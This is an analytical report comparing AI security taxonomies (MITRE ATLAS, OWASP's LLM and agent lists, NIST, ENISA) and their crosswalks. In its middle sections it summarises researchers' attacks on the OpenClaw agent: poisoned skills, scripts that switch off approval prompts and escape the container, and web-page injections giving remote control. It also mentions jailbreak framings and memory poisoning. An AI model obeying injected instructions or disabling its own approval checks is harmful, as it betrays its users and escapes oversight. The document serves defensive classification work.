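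ATLAS displays its tactics as columns in a matrix, with model access well before attack staging. But in this case the team did most of its preparation elsewhere, before it touched the live model, so monitoring the interface for somebody experimenting with odd inputs would have given little warning.

A case study records what one attacker did, but it doesn't show which steps were necessary. Step 1 may have been only a convenience, and a defender who took down the publications might find that the other five steps worked just as well without it.

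### Real attacks and research demonstrations

The Azure case was a test by a *red team*, a group that attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses, although its title suggests that criminals caused an outage. ATLAS gives each case study a type, which separates such exercises from incidents, but other people who use the data tend to leave the type out. EC-Council calls all 57 case studies "real-world", and Tidjon and Khomh use the same term for a sample that includes academic papers.

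Some of the cases are real attacks. In 2016, users of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations, taught it to write offensive messages. The profile *MITRE Corporation* lists a case added in January 2026, SesameOp, which is malware that used an OpenAI service to pass commands to infected computers. It is an unusual kind of AI attack because the intruders did not need to fool a model.

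The maturity label describes a technique, so it doesn't show whether a given case was a real attack. For example, researchers built a poisoned add-on for an agent in January 2026 to show that it was possible. MITRE rates the technique, a compromise of AI software in the supply chain, as *Realized*, presumably because attackers have used it against other systems. A reader who wants to know how often attackers have done something has to filter the case studies by type first, which leaves fewer than 57.

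### Techniques for agents

The September 2025 release added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, most of them about agents. MITRE developed the agent entries with Zenity, an agent security company. In several, an attacker searches an agent's configuration for passwords, studies it to learn what tools the agent has, or changes it. Others cover stealing data through the agent's tools. MITRE also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation", a sign of how products had changed.

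*AI Agent Context Poisoning* is probably the most useful of these additions. It has one sub-technique for instructions planted in an agent's long-term memory and another for those planted in a single conversation. An investigator who sees the first label knows that the agent's memory has to be cleaned, which they could not tell from NISTAML.015 alone.

ATLAS gained more agent techniques early in 2026, and this time particular events prompted some of the work. In a report of 9 February, MITRE (2026) examined four cases involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act across a user's files, accounts and programs without asking at each step. All four were the work of security researchers.

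| Date | What the researchers found or did |
|---|---|
| 25 January | Found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet, read stored passwords and took over the agent's container by chatting with it |
| 26 January | Published a poisoned "skill", or add-on, with a hidden prompt that could run code on a user's computer |
| 1 February | Took over the user's computer after one click on a link |
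| 3 February | Hid instructions in a web page that made the agent take continuing orders from a remote server |

In the second case, the attack exploited trust as well as software. The researchers abused flaws in the registry where people share skills to get the skill more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, which made it look popular and safe.

The one-click case has no obvious place in NIST's taxonomy, because it began with a conventional flaw in OpenClaw's software. ATLAS has a name for each of its main steps. The user opens a malicious page (*User Execution: Malicious Link*). A script on the page changes the agent's settings so that it no longer asks for approval (*Modify AI Agent Configuration*). Finally, the script makes the agent run commands directly on the computer instead of inside an isolated container (*Escape to Host*), according to PromptRiskDB, which republishes ATLAS records.

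The case of 3 February is much longer. PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection* lists 18 steps and 17 techniques. NIST would probably put the whole attack in a single class, indirect prompt injection.

MITRE reported finding seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw". This seems to contradict its statement, in the same paragraph, that all the techniques had been demonstrated or used elsewhere. It may have meant that they were new to ATLAS, but even that reading doesn't fit the report's table, which mixes new entries with older ones. *Modify AI Agent Configuration* and *AI Agent Context Poisoning* had been in ATLAS since September.

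### Two searches for missing threats

Researchers at Polytechnique Montréal did two studies to look for threats missing from ATLAS. Tidjon and Khomh did the first in 2022, when ATLAS had 15 case studies. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, for the word "attack" and found 60 records from 2018 to 2022. Only 13 mentioned recognisable tactics or techniques, and removing near-duplicates left eight. The researchers added 14 well-known research papers and searched about 850 code repositories for reports of security flaws.

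They concluded that 32 attack scenarios were missing from ATLAS, but their tables list only 22 (the eight incidents and the 14 papers). They also report that the missing scenarios involve 13 tactics, although by their own count ATLAS had only 12. The figure of 13 seems to come from adding the seven tactics in the incidents to the six in the papers. Five tactics appear in both groups, so the correct total is eight.

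Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (2025). By then ATLAS had 26 case studies and 52 techniques. AI agents running on GPT-4o searched academic databases, found 4,820 articles and extracted threats from a random sample of 300. The researchers combined the results with incident records and code repositories, and reported 26 attack scenarios that ATLAS did not have.

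This gap is less substantial than it sounds, because 22 of the 26 are the same incidents and papers as in 2022. The other four all concern prompt injection, for which ATLAS already had a technique. The study describes all 26 with ATLAS's own technique names, so it found missing case studies rather than missing kinds of attack.

Several of the 26 shouldn't be in ATLAS anyway:

- The DAO hack was a theft of cryptocurrency and did not involve machine learning.
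- In a $35 million bank fraud, criminals cloned a company director's voice. They used AI, but they did not attack an AI system.
- A military drone in Libya may have attacked soldiers without human control. The study files this under *Cost Harvesting*, which means running up a victim's computing bills.
- Two entries about stickers that misled a Tesla come from the same research by Tencent, once as the original report and once as a news story.
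- Two of the papers are not attacks at all. One introduced a way of generating images, and the other proposed a defence.

Both studies also record the work of Barreno and colleagues as evasion, although its best-known experiments poisoned a spam filter's training data.

Foundjem and colleagues found 35 types of vulnerability in their search of code repositories, most often flaws that let someone crash a program. These matter to anyone who runs the software, but they are weaknesses in ordinary code, and public databases of software flaws already track them. ATLAS needs an entry for exploiting such a flaw to reach an AI system, rather than a separate entry for each flaw.

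The most plausible gaps are in a separate list of six threats to language models, which includes tampering with the human ratings that developers use to train a model and recovering private training text from the small updates that fine-tuning produces. Checking these threats against ATLAS takes some work because the study's "ATLAS IDs" are not ATLAS identifiers and look like ATT&CK numbers with new meanings. For example, T1040 is ATT&CK's number for eavesdropping on network traffic, but the study uses it for extracting a model's parameters.

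Neither study is a good guide to the current version. ATLAS now has about twice as many techniques and case studies as when Foundjem and colleagues collected their data, and many of the additions cover agents, which their 26 scenarios barely touch. Their broader point still holds, since a collection of 57 cases must leave out most published attacks. But missing examples are weak evidence that a defender who uses ATLAS would overlook a type of attack.

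### Is ATLAS too late?

ATLAS is often criticized for adding attacks only after there is evidence for them, which means attackers will always be ahead of it. Its supporters usually reply that this evidence makes it worth trusting. A security team can read what somebody did, try the same steps on its own system and see whether they work. ENISA's 2020 list gives no comparable evidence for many of its threats.

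The OpenClaw cases are a fair test of the criticism because their dates are known. MITRE published its report eight days after the one-click attack and six days after the last of the four. It had also listed *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, a central step in the one-click attack, more than four months earlier. On this evidence the criticism is out of date, at least for attacks that get a lot of attention. MITRE chose OpenClaw because many people were talking about it, and it might take much longer to report an attack on an obscure medical system.

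The delay was greater for defences. In the February report, the mitigations for all three steps of the one-click attack were "still under investigation". A company that read it would have known exactly how the attack worked but had to decide for itself what to do. Collecting evidence of attacks seems to be faster than collecting evidence about what stops them.

Waiting for evidence is a drawback when a new kind of system appears, because nobody has had time to attack it. The *Feasible* level reduces this problem, since it requires only a research result. Designers still have to think about attacks that nobody has tried, and classes based on an attacker's goals and capabilities, like NIST's, are better suited to that.

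### Why doesn't it rank attacks?

ATLAS does not score techniques by likelihood or harm, so a company that can afford three new defences gets little help in deciding which of the 101 techniques to defend against. The maturity filter helps somewhat, and MITRE's OpenClaw report treats maturity as "a proxy for real-world likelihood", but it is a rough proxy. A technique that one attacker used once in 2016 is *Realized*, while one that researchers repeat every week with a free tool may only be *Demonstrated*.

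MITRE also mapped the four attacks together to find "chokepoint" techniques on which attackers rely, as described in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026). The common ones included prompt injection, invoking the agent's tools and changing its configuration. These are sensible places to put a defence, since blocking one might interrupt several attacks. But researchers chose which attacks to demonstrate, so these four are a poor basis for calling a technique likely.

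Larger counts have the same weakness. Foundjem and colleagues report that attack staging was the most common tactic, with 30 occurrences in 93 scenarios, followed by impact with 21 and resource development with 15. Tidjon and Khomh had reported the same three numbers in 2022 for 89 scenarios, so apparently nobody recalculated them for the new sample. Even correct totals would mostly reflect what researchers like to publish.

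The reply about documentation is weaker here, because proving that an attack works doesn't show that it is common or harmful. A better defence of ATLAS is that nobody has the data for a reliable score. To estimate how often attacks succeed, we would need to know how many attackers failed and how many victims kept quiet, and case studies don't include either figure. Foundjem and colleagues trained a model to predict severity, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the reference scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. That might help to sort a long list, but a company would still have to work out the harm for itself, because the harm depends on what the hijacked agent is allowed to do, which the technique's name doesn't indicate.

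## OWASP's ranked lists of risks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) ranks risks, whereas ATLAS doesn't rank attacks. OWASP is an online community, backed by a US non-profit foundation, that publishes free guidance and tools for software security. Its best-known publication is a top ten of risks to web applications. In 2023 it added a top ten for applications built on large language models (LLMs), and in December 2025 another for agents.

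A top ten has a narrower purpose than a taxonomy. According to a newsletter from OWASP (2024), the LLM list should tell people which risks to worry about when they deploy an application with LLM components. A developer with a week left before release can work through ten entries, but probably not the 101 techniques in ATLAS. Because the list is so short, most attacks have no entry of their own. The list also covers only applications that use language models, so it excludes attacks on a road sign classifier.

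### The current entries

The current edition of OWASP's LLM list is dated 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). The table's earlier rankings for each entry, or its closest predecessor, come from a comparison in Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells tests for AI agents. OWASP ranks the entries but does not group them by kind, so the kinds in the third column are one reasonable reading of its definitions.

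| 2026 | Entry | Kind | What it covers | 2025 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Attack | Input that changes the model's behaviour against the developer's intention | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Harm | Confidential data reaching an unauthorised channel | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Design fault | A model with more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs | 6 | 8 |
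| 4 | Supply chain | Route of attack | Compromised models, data or tools from outside | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Attack | Tampering with data or a model to change its behaviour | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Design fault | Uncontrolled use that blocks a service, runs up costs or lets someone copy the model | 10 | 4 |
| 7 | Misinformation | Harm | False or misleading output that people or programs believe | 9 | 9 |
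| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Harm | Leaks of instructions and other material that users should not see | 7 | None |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Design fault | Flaws in the search that selects material for a model | 8 | None |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Design fault | Other software using the model's output without checking it | 5 | 2 |

OWASP numbers its list for agents separately, from ASI01 to ASI10. OWASP labels the first edition 2026, but it came out on 9 December 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. OWASP does not appear to have replaced it. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists goal hijacking and rogue agents among the entries. ASI06, "Memory & Context Poisoning", would fit the hidden instruction that an agent saves on Monday and follows on Friday, for which NIST has no separate identifier.

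OWASP separates the two lists by the model's role. The LLM list covers models that are one component of an application, while the other covers models that act, with tools, a memory and effects on other systems. Excessive agency fits this division badly, since it is on the LLM list but rose to third place there because agents were doing damage. OWASP sensibly advises people to read both lists, but this leaves a company with twenty entries and no common ranking.

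### Proposals and votes

ChatGPT wrote the first draft of OWASP's top ten for LLM applications. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, recounts in an O'Reilly book chapter, *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, that he collected research papers and blog posts in spring 2023 and summarised them with ChatGPT. He then gave it examples from OWASP's list for web applications and asked for a similar top ten for LLMs. According to OWASP (2023), nearly 500 experts, more than 125 of them active, worked on the version published that August. They wrote up 43 threats and reduced them to ten in several rounds of voting.

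For the 2025 edition, OWASP (2024) planned to hold votes on the existing entries and new proposals, merge entries, and then hold a vote on their order. The June newsletter from OWASP (2024) lists 34 candidates, including backdoors, privacy violations and the "Malicious LLM Tuner", which is a kind of person rather than a risk. Two candidates were about leaks of a system prompt, the hidden instructions that an application's designer gives the model. Five were about using AI to deceive people or attack other systems, rather than attacks on AI.

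By October, 12 candidate risks remained, and OWASP (2024) asked voters to choose ten. Unless voters also rank their choices, such a vote mostly shows which two candidates have the least support.

*Call for Data! Contribute Now to the Top 10 for LLM 2.0* (Guilherme Junior, 2024) invited organisations to send OWASP datasets during May and June 2024. But Wilson later told the software security company ReversingLabs that 2026 was the first time the project had enough data to influence its decisions. The order of the 2023 and 2025 lists therefore rests on expert opinion. OWASP's web list drew on more data, which came from over 40 organisations for the 2021 edition.

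Opinion is useful when the technology is new because it can cover risks that have not yet caused incidents. Mello's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM 2.0* reports that Wilson wanted to hear about emerging risks that might not yet show up in the project's data. A list based only on past incidents would lag behind new risks, as critics say ATLAS does.

Many of the experts also have a commercial interest in AI security. When OWASP (2024) introduced sponsorship with the 2025 edition, the first 11 sponsors included HiddenLayer, Lakera and Prompt Security, which sell protection for AI systems. Prompt Security's chief executive was on the core team for that edition. These ties are a reason to read the ranking as the view of a particular profession rather than an estimate of how much harm each risk causes. They don't show that anyone voted for commercial reasons, and people who defend systems for a living know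 a good deal about attacks.

### What the incident data changed

For the 2026 edition, OWASP collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for automated classifiers to sort. OWASP gave the experts' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter, so that one unusual year could not overturn the experts' judgement.

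The rankings by vote and by recorded incidents differed most for misinformation, which was near the bottom by vote but near the top by incidents. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone.

OWASP can't have applied the weights to positions. If prompt injection was first in the vote and eleventh or lower in the record, its weighted average position would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, on which the vote and the record agreed, would have averaged about 2 and come first. OWASP presumably combined scores of some kind, in which prompt injection had a large lead among voters.

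Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation for the low number of recorded incidents: teams "fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This may be true, but the same explanation would fit any risk that experts fear and that rarely appears in the record, so the low number isn't evidence for the explanation.

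The choice of records probably affects the order too. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, used the 2025 list to label 100 GitHub security advisories, which are public notices of software flaws. Prompt injection applied to 18 of them, behind only supply chain (44) and excessive agency (20), and misinformation applied to none. A software advisory would not normally describe a chatbot's false answer, but a database of AI harm could easily include one. OWASP could therefore have got a different order by combining its databases in different proportions.

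### New attacks or new names?

The 2025 edition dropped two entries from 2023 and added two new ones. Only one of these four changes clearly reflects new ways to attack a system.

That entry covers vector and embedding weaknesses. An embedding, or vector, is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Many applications use embeddings to find documents related to a question and pass them to the model, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). As RAG became common, OWASP's members asked for guidance on it. RAG creates some separate problems that don't involve hidden instructions. An attacker may be able to reconstruct private text from its embedding, or one customer's search may return another customer's documents. But the entry applied to only one of the 100 advisories.

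The other addition, system prompt leakage, was mostly a new name for risks already on the list. OWASP cited recent incidents and strong demand from members, but the editor of its July 2024 newsletter had suggested covering the problem under three existing entries, including prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure. In 2026 OWASP renamed the entry hidden context exposure and widened it to include other material that an application gives the model without showing the user, such as descriptions of its tools. This change was more substantial, because applications now give models more material that can leak.

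OWASP removed "model theft" as a separate entry and moved the subject into "unbounded consumption", presumably because query limits make models harder to copy. That category fits less well when a thief uses a stolen password to download the model's file.

OWASP also dropped the name "insecure plugin design" and moved the entry's contents to excessive agency, which covers what a tool may do, and supply chain, which covers where the tool came from. OWASP's working page, *V2 (2024) New Entry Submissions* (2024), had marked the entry for removal. It called some of the existing names "nonsensical" and argued that a vulnerability's name should not contain words such as "insecure". OWASP accordingly renamed "insecure output handling" to "improper output handling", although the new name is hardly more informative.

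Some new names did change the meaning. "Overreliance", which described a user's mistake, became "misinformation", which describes the model's output. "Model denial of service" became "unbounded consumption" to include an attacker who runs up a large bill for the service's owner without taking the service down.

In 2026 OWASP kept all ten categories but changed the rank of eight. It added new attacks to existing categories. Instructions hidden in images or audio went into prompt injection, and using fine-tuning to remove a model's safety behaviour went into data and model poisoning. OWASP's reason was that narrow new categories would fragment the list. This is probably right for a top ten, but readers who look only at the category names can miss new attacks.

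A risk can also fall in rank while OWASP widens its scope. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth even though OWASP expanded it to cover, for example, insecure code written by AI assistants.

### Attacks, faults and harms in one list

Prompt injection is usually an attack, excessive agency is a design fault and misinformation is a harm, but none of the three requires an attacker. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's definition of prompt injection also covers a legitimate user's input that changes the model's behaviour in a way the developer did not intend. OWASP defines excessive agency as a weakness that allows damaging actions regardless of why the model misbehaves, and a model can produce misinformation without being attacked.

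One incident can therefore fit several entries, which means the list fails Howard and Longstaff's test of exclusivity. Shifat and colleagues gave more than one label to 37 of their 100 advisories, and seven combined prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency. In one of these, an attacker's prompt influenced the instructions that a model sent to a tool, and the application passed them unchecked to a program that could run commands.

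This is less of a fault for a developer than it sounds, because each label suggests a different fix. The developer of the email assistant that can pay invoices can filter incoming mail for hidden instructions (prompt injection), compare the payment details with known suppliers before the bank receives them (improper output handling), and require a person to approve large payments (excessive agency). Any one of these might stop a false invoice from being paid. The entry on misinformation adds a case that a list of attacks would leave out, in which the assistant misreads a genuine invoice and pays ten times too much.

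Larry Maccherone, founder of the company Lumenize, disputes that agency is a fault. He told ReversingLabs that limiting an AI system's agency also limits its ability to find and repair its own security flaws. That is a drawback for a system whose job is to repair software, but an email assistant can summarise invoices without permission to pay them.

Ranking such different things against each other also causes trouble, because the ranks show how much each risk worries people, which is not always the order in which to fix them. Prompt injection often causes an incident, and excessive agency is often the reason it does serious damage. Prompt injection ranks higher, but the main advice in the 2026 edition, as quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to make sure that nothing important breaks when someone fools it. A developer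 who followed that advice would probably start with excessive agency, the third entry.

### Audits and product tests

OWASP's lists have no legal force, but Respan reports that auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline. If a hospital buys a chatbot to answer patients' questions and the supplier's report shows a pass for each of the ten entries, the hospital might conclude that the chatbot is secure.

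Some of those passes may mean very little. A tester who can only talk to the chatbot can try prompt injection but cannot check where the model came from or who could change its training data, so supply chain and poisoning remain untested. Ordinary conversations would not reveal a backdoor either. If the chatbot doesn't search any documents, the entry on vectors and embeddings may not apply. The report should record "not tested" and "not applicable" separately from "passed".

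The ten entries also leave a lot out. A tester might ask the chatbot for patients' records but never test for membership inference, which has no entry of its own. OWASP's definition of sensitive information disclosure does include leaks through signals such as the probabilities a model assigns to words, but a tester working from the ten titles could easily miss this. The hospital's diagnostic model would need a different list if it is not a language model.

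Ordinary software flaws are another gap. Shifat and colleagues found that most of the advisories involved familiar weaknesses, such as letting an attacker insert commands or failing to ask for a password. They recommend using OWASP's list to describe how an attacker could reach a flaw through the model, along with the Common Weakness Enumeration, a general catalogue of software flaws, to describe what is wrong with the code.

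Even a careful report can mislead if it cites an OWASP identifier without the year, because the meaning can change between editions. LLM06 meant sensitive information disclosure in 2023, excessive agency in 2025 and unbounded consumption in 2026. DeepStrike's *OWASP LLM Top 10 Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that OWASP's main page for the list still showed the 2025 entries in November 2026. Two suppliers could therefore both report a pass on LLM06 in the same month, one after testing what its chatbot is allowed to do and the other after testing how many resources a user can make it consume.

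## Where the schemes agree and conflict

The four main schemes classify different kinds of things, so entries with similar names may not describe the same attack.

| | NIST taxonomy | ENISA 2021 | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP LLM list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit classified | Class of attack | Threat | Technique, or one step of an attack | Risk |
| Sorting principle | System type, lifecycle stage, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge | Six main threats with sub-threats, marked by lifecycle stage | The tactic that the step serves | Rank |
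| Evidence for an entry | Published research | Literature review and an expert group | At least a research result | Expert votes (75%) and incident records (25%) |
| Accidents | Out | In | Out | In |
| Current version | March 2025, with a draft successor | December 2021 | Monthly releases | August 2026 |

The schemes agree most about attacks on how a model is built. All four have an entry for poisoning and at least one for compromised suppliers or components, though the boundaries differ. Vassilev and colleagues limit supply chain attacks to those that exploit how models learn, such as a poisoned model, whereas ENISA includes a tampered software library as an example. The schemes agree less about attacks on finished models, especially language models, which few companies used when ENISA wrote its list.

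### Three attacks in four schemes

In the first attack, a web page with hidden instructions makes an assistant forward private mail. In the second, someone sends an input built to exhaust computing time. In the third, a rival copies a model by querying it. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) supplies most of the ATLAS matches below. MITRE has since changed "ML" to "AI" in its names.

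| Attack | NIST | ENISA 2021 | ATLAS | OWASP 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions forward mail | Several: indirect prompt injection (.015) and compromising connected resources (.039) | One vague entry for the leak (data disclosure), none for the method | Several, including LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) and AI Agent Tool Invocation | Several: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency |
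| Input exhausts computing time | One for predictive AI (energy-latency, .014), unclear for generative AI | One: denial of service | Several: Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) and Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034) | One broad entry: unbounded consumption |
| Queries copy a model | One for predictive AI (model extraction, .031), one vague entry for generative AI (data extraction, .038) | Two that overlap: oracle and model disclosure | One: Extract ML Model (AML.T0024.002) | One vague entry: unbounded consumption |

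The NIST taxonomy includes an attack almost identical to the first, in which a model in an email program forwards messages to an attacker's inbox. It has two identifiers because .015 describes how the instructions arrive and .039 describes what the attacker gains. An attack can also have two goals, and Vassilev and colleagues describe one that makes a model gather information about its user and then leak it, which they call a blend of integrity and privacy attacks.

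ENISA's "data disclosure" category covers any leak of data that the system handles. ENISA lists the causes as poor access control, handling errors and sharing data with a model's provider. A team that planned only for these might restrict who can open a mailbox but still let an AI assistant with access to it follow instructions on web pages.

ATLAS gives the mail theft several entries because it records each step of the attack separately. OWASP also gives it several, but because its list includes attacks, harms and design faults. A count of entries in either scheme would therefore include the same theft more than once.

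ENISA has the clearest entry for the second attack, even though its list is the oldest. The entry names the "sponge example", an input designed to increase a model's computing time. But it also covers data in the wrong format, so an attack and an innocent mistake get the same label.

NIST's identifier .014 would fit a sponge example, but the index lists it only for predictive AI. For a chatbot, the identifier depends on who supplied the input. If a third party hid an instruction in a web page telling the chatbot to perform a long task, the identifier given in the text is .017. If the user typed the instruction, the best match is prompt injection (.018) with availability as the goal.

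OWASP uses one entry for both the second and third attacks. Limits on queries help against both, but a patient rival could copy a model with a normal number of paid queries each day, which wouldn't look unbounded. If a report gives only this entry, the owner can't tell whether to expect a large bill or a new competitor. The list has no entry for the theft of a model that is not a language model.

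### Privacy, oracles and poisoning

NIST's "privacy" group includes the theft of a model that contains nobody's personal data. Vassilev and colleagues say in a footnote that if such a leak harms individuals, for example through identity theft, it may also count as a privacy event in the more usual sense. Kiribuchi and colleagues instead use the security term "confidentiality". The difference could cause trouble in a hospital that sends every "privacy compromise" to its data protection officer, because under NIST's term the officer would receive reports of copied models as well as reports of exposed patient data.

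Other schemes put privacy elsewhere. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public collection of flaws in AI systems. AVID files model theft under security. The paper lists privacy under ethics in its summary of AVID's categories but under performance in its full table.

ENISA's term "oracle" refers to querying the model, and covers model extraction, membership inference and inversion, which reconstructs what typical training data looks like. NIST separates these by what the attacker learns, as .031, .033 and .032 respectively. ENISA adds that an oracle attack can be a step towards evasion or poisoning, so the term also seems to include the queries in NIST's black-box evasion (.025).

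An "oracle attack" in a company's records could therefore match any of at least four NIST identifiers. Nobody can choose between them unless the record also includes what the attacker learned or did next. The choice also affects the defence, because differential privacy limits membership inference but does not prevent someone from copying the model.

The schemes seem to share the term "poisoning", but it now covers more than attacks on training. NIST's glossary limits poisoning to interference during training, but the "knowledge base poisoning" in the same document affects a model that is already trained. ATLAS has a similar technique called RAG Poisoning, and OWASP's list for agents includes memory and context poisoning. These attacks leave the model's parameters unchanged, so removing the planted text may be enough, whereas a model with poisoned parameters may need retraining.

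OWASP also broadened the term "poisoning" in 2026 to include fine-tuning circumvention, which NIST treats as a way to enable misuse. NIST's separation seems better because a poisoner tampers with a model that other people rely on, while someone who removes a model's refusals may be changing only their own copy.

### Jailbreak or prompt injection?

Writers distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection in different ways. NIST's glossary defines a jailbreak by its purpose, as a direct prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", and prompt injection by its mechanism, as an attack that "exploits the concatenation of untrusted input with a prompt" from a more trusted party.

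OWASP defines prompt injection by its effect. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* paraphrases the 2025 version as "user inputs unintentionally alter the behavior or output of an LLM", with harmful content among the possible results. This would include most jailbreaks. The word "unintentionally" is confusing, since an attacker deliberately alters the behaviour in a way the developer did not intend.

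ATLAS has separate techniques for LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) and LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054), while Kiribuchi and colleagues put both under prompt injection.

Suppose a user asks a model for a poison recipe by framing it as a scene in a novel, and no application designer has given the model any instructions. This is a jailbreak but not a prompt injection under NIST's definitions. The closest match is LLM Jailbreak in ATLAS and prompt injection in OWASP's list. A company that switched from NIST's definitions to OWASP's could therefore count more prompt injections even if its users behaved the same way.

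NIST does not always follow its own definitions. The glossary limits jailbreaks to direct prompting, but the text also lists jailbreaking as a technique for indirect prompt injection. The evasion section includes an attack that meets the glossary's definition of a jailbreak. In it, an attacker draws a forbidden word as a picture made of typed characters, and a chatbot that would refuse the plain word gives the harmful answer.

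People who write incident records can avoid much of this confusion by stating who supplied the text and what it bypassed, such as the designer's instructions or the model's refusal to discuss poisons. Readers could then apply whichever definition they need.

### Why the totals cannot be compared

A recount of the attack identifiers in Vassilev and colleagues' index also gives 23, but other ways of counting are just as defensible.

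| What one counts in the NIST taxonomy | Total |
|---|---|
| Lines in the index for specific attacks | 36 |
| Different attack identifiers in the index | 23 |
| Different attack names in the index | 21 |
| Attack identifiers in the index or the text | 25 |
| Attack identifiers in the predictive AI index | 15 |
| Attack identifiers in the generative AI index | 13 |

Model poisoning has three identifiers, so there are fewer names than identifiers. The text adds two more identifiers, .016 and .017. Five identifiers appear in both the predictive and the generative index.

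ENISA's 2021 count of 13 threats combines six main threats with their seven sub-threats. NIST's total would be 28 if its five broad groups were counted along with its 23 identifiers. ENISA's 2020 total of 74 covered floods, legal disputes and much else, so the drop to 13 reflects a narrower scope and broader categories.

OWASP's list has ten entries because the format requires ten, regardless of how many attacks are known. OWASP also publishes other lists, and its mapping project counts 51 vulnerabilities across four of them.

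A larger total doesn't show better coverage either. NIST has more identifiers than ENISA has threats, but none for human error or an unreported incident. Looking for the same set of attacks in every scheme is a better way to compare coverage.

### What crosswalks keep and lose

A crosswalk is a table that matches the entries of one scheme to those of another. Kiribuchi and colleagues, who work at the Japan AI Safety Institute and its government-backed host agency, published crosswalks from their own scheme to NIST's taxonomy and to ATLAS. Their scheme sorts attacks by technical method into 11 types. One type, gathering information about training data, has six subtypes, so there are 16 attacks to match.

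The table below sorts the schemes' entries by how closely they match. An exact match is a single entry for essentially the same attack. A partial match is an entry broader or narrower than the attack, or several entries that each cover part of it.

| Match | NIST | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 5: model extraction, membership inference, property inference, data reconstruction, energy-latency | 3: model extraction, membership inference, model inversion |
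| Partial | 9: attribute inference, model inversion, data extraction, model poisoning, data poisoning, evasion, prompt stealing, prompt injection, Rowhammer | 8: data reconstruction, data extraction, model poisoning, data poisoning, evasion, energy-latency, prompt injection, code injection |
| Missing | 2: code injection, adversarial fine-tuning | 5: attribute inference, property inference, prompt stealing, adversarial fine-tuning, Rowhammer |

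Fewer than a third of the attacks have an exact match in either scheme. In some partial matches, one identifier covers several attacks that Kiribuchi and colleagues separate. For example, NIST's .032 covers attribute inference, model inversion and data reconstruction. In others, one attack is split among several identifiers. Data poisoning corresponds to five NIST identifiers and prompt injection to six.

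These matches lose information when a specific term is translated into a broader one. Targeted poisoning (.024) translates into "data poisoning", but a person who sees only "data poisoning" cannot tell which of the five identifiers it came from. Translating indirect prompt injection (.015) into "prompt injection" drops the fact that a third party wrote the instructions, so the company might ban a user who did nothing wrong.

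Using crosswalks in sequence can change one attack into another. Suppose an analyst starts with NIST's energy-latency attack (.014), which the crosswalk maps to two ATLAS techniques, including Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043). A colleague who receives only that technique and looks it up in the same crosswalk will find it under both energy-latency and evasion. The colleague may then choose evasion (.022) and record an attack that slows a service as one that causes wrong answers. Each match is reasonable because both attacks involve crafting adversarial data.

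Blank entries in a crosswalk also need careful reading. NIST's report describes fine-tuning circumvention but gives it no identifier. Kiribuchi and colleagues write that the report does not cover adversarial fine-tuning, which appears to be the same kind of attack. Code injection is blank because NIST leaves conventional attacks on software to other taxonomies. A useful crosswalk would distinguish attacks described without an identifier from those deliberately excluded and those overlooked.

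Kiribuchi and colleagues criticise NIST for listing the same attacks more than once under different goals. They give indirect prompt injection (.015) and misaligned outputs (.027) as an example of identical attacks. This slightly overstates the overlap, because indirect injection can also be used to steal data or disrupt a service, while .027 covers only integrity. Their objection to the three numbers for model poisoning is stronger.

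Their own classification is easier to read but still has some overlaps. It lists Rowhammer, an attack that disturbs a computer's memory cells, as a separate type, although they match it to NIST's model extraction because an attacker can use it to steal a model. The classification also leaves out the attacker's goal, so a spammer who poisons data to ruin a filter for everyone falls into the same category as one who does it to get a single message through.

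Crosswalks also go out of date. This one uses the ATLAS names from before September 2025, when MITRE added many of its techniques for agents. Each match should therefore list the version of each scheme.

### Matching risks to controls and cases

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (1 September 2026) is much larger. It maps the 51 vulnerabilities from OWASP's lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS, ISO standards and the EU AI Act. That makes 1,275 possible pairs of a vulnerability and a framework, without counting individual controls.

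Unlike the Japanese crosswalk, this one matches risks with framework controls that help with them. A match doesn't mean that two entries describe the same attack. For example, a rule limiting access might help against prompt injection, data leaks and poisoning. These matches can help a compliance team find gaps, but they aren't suitable for translating incident records.

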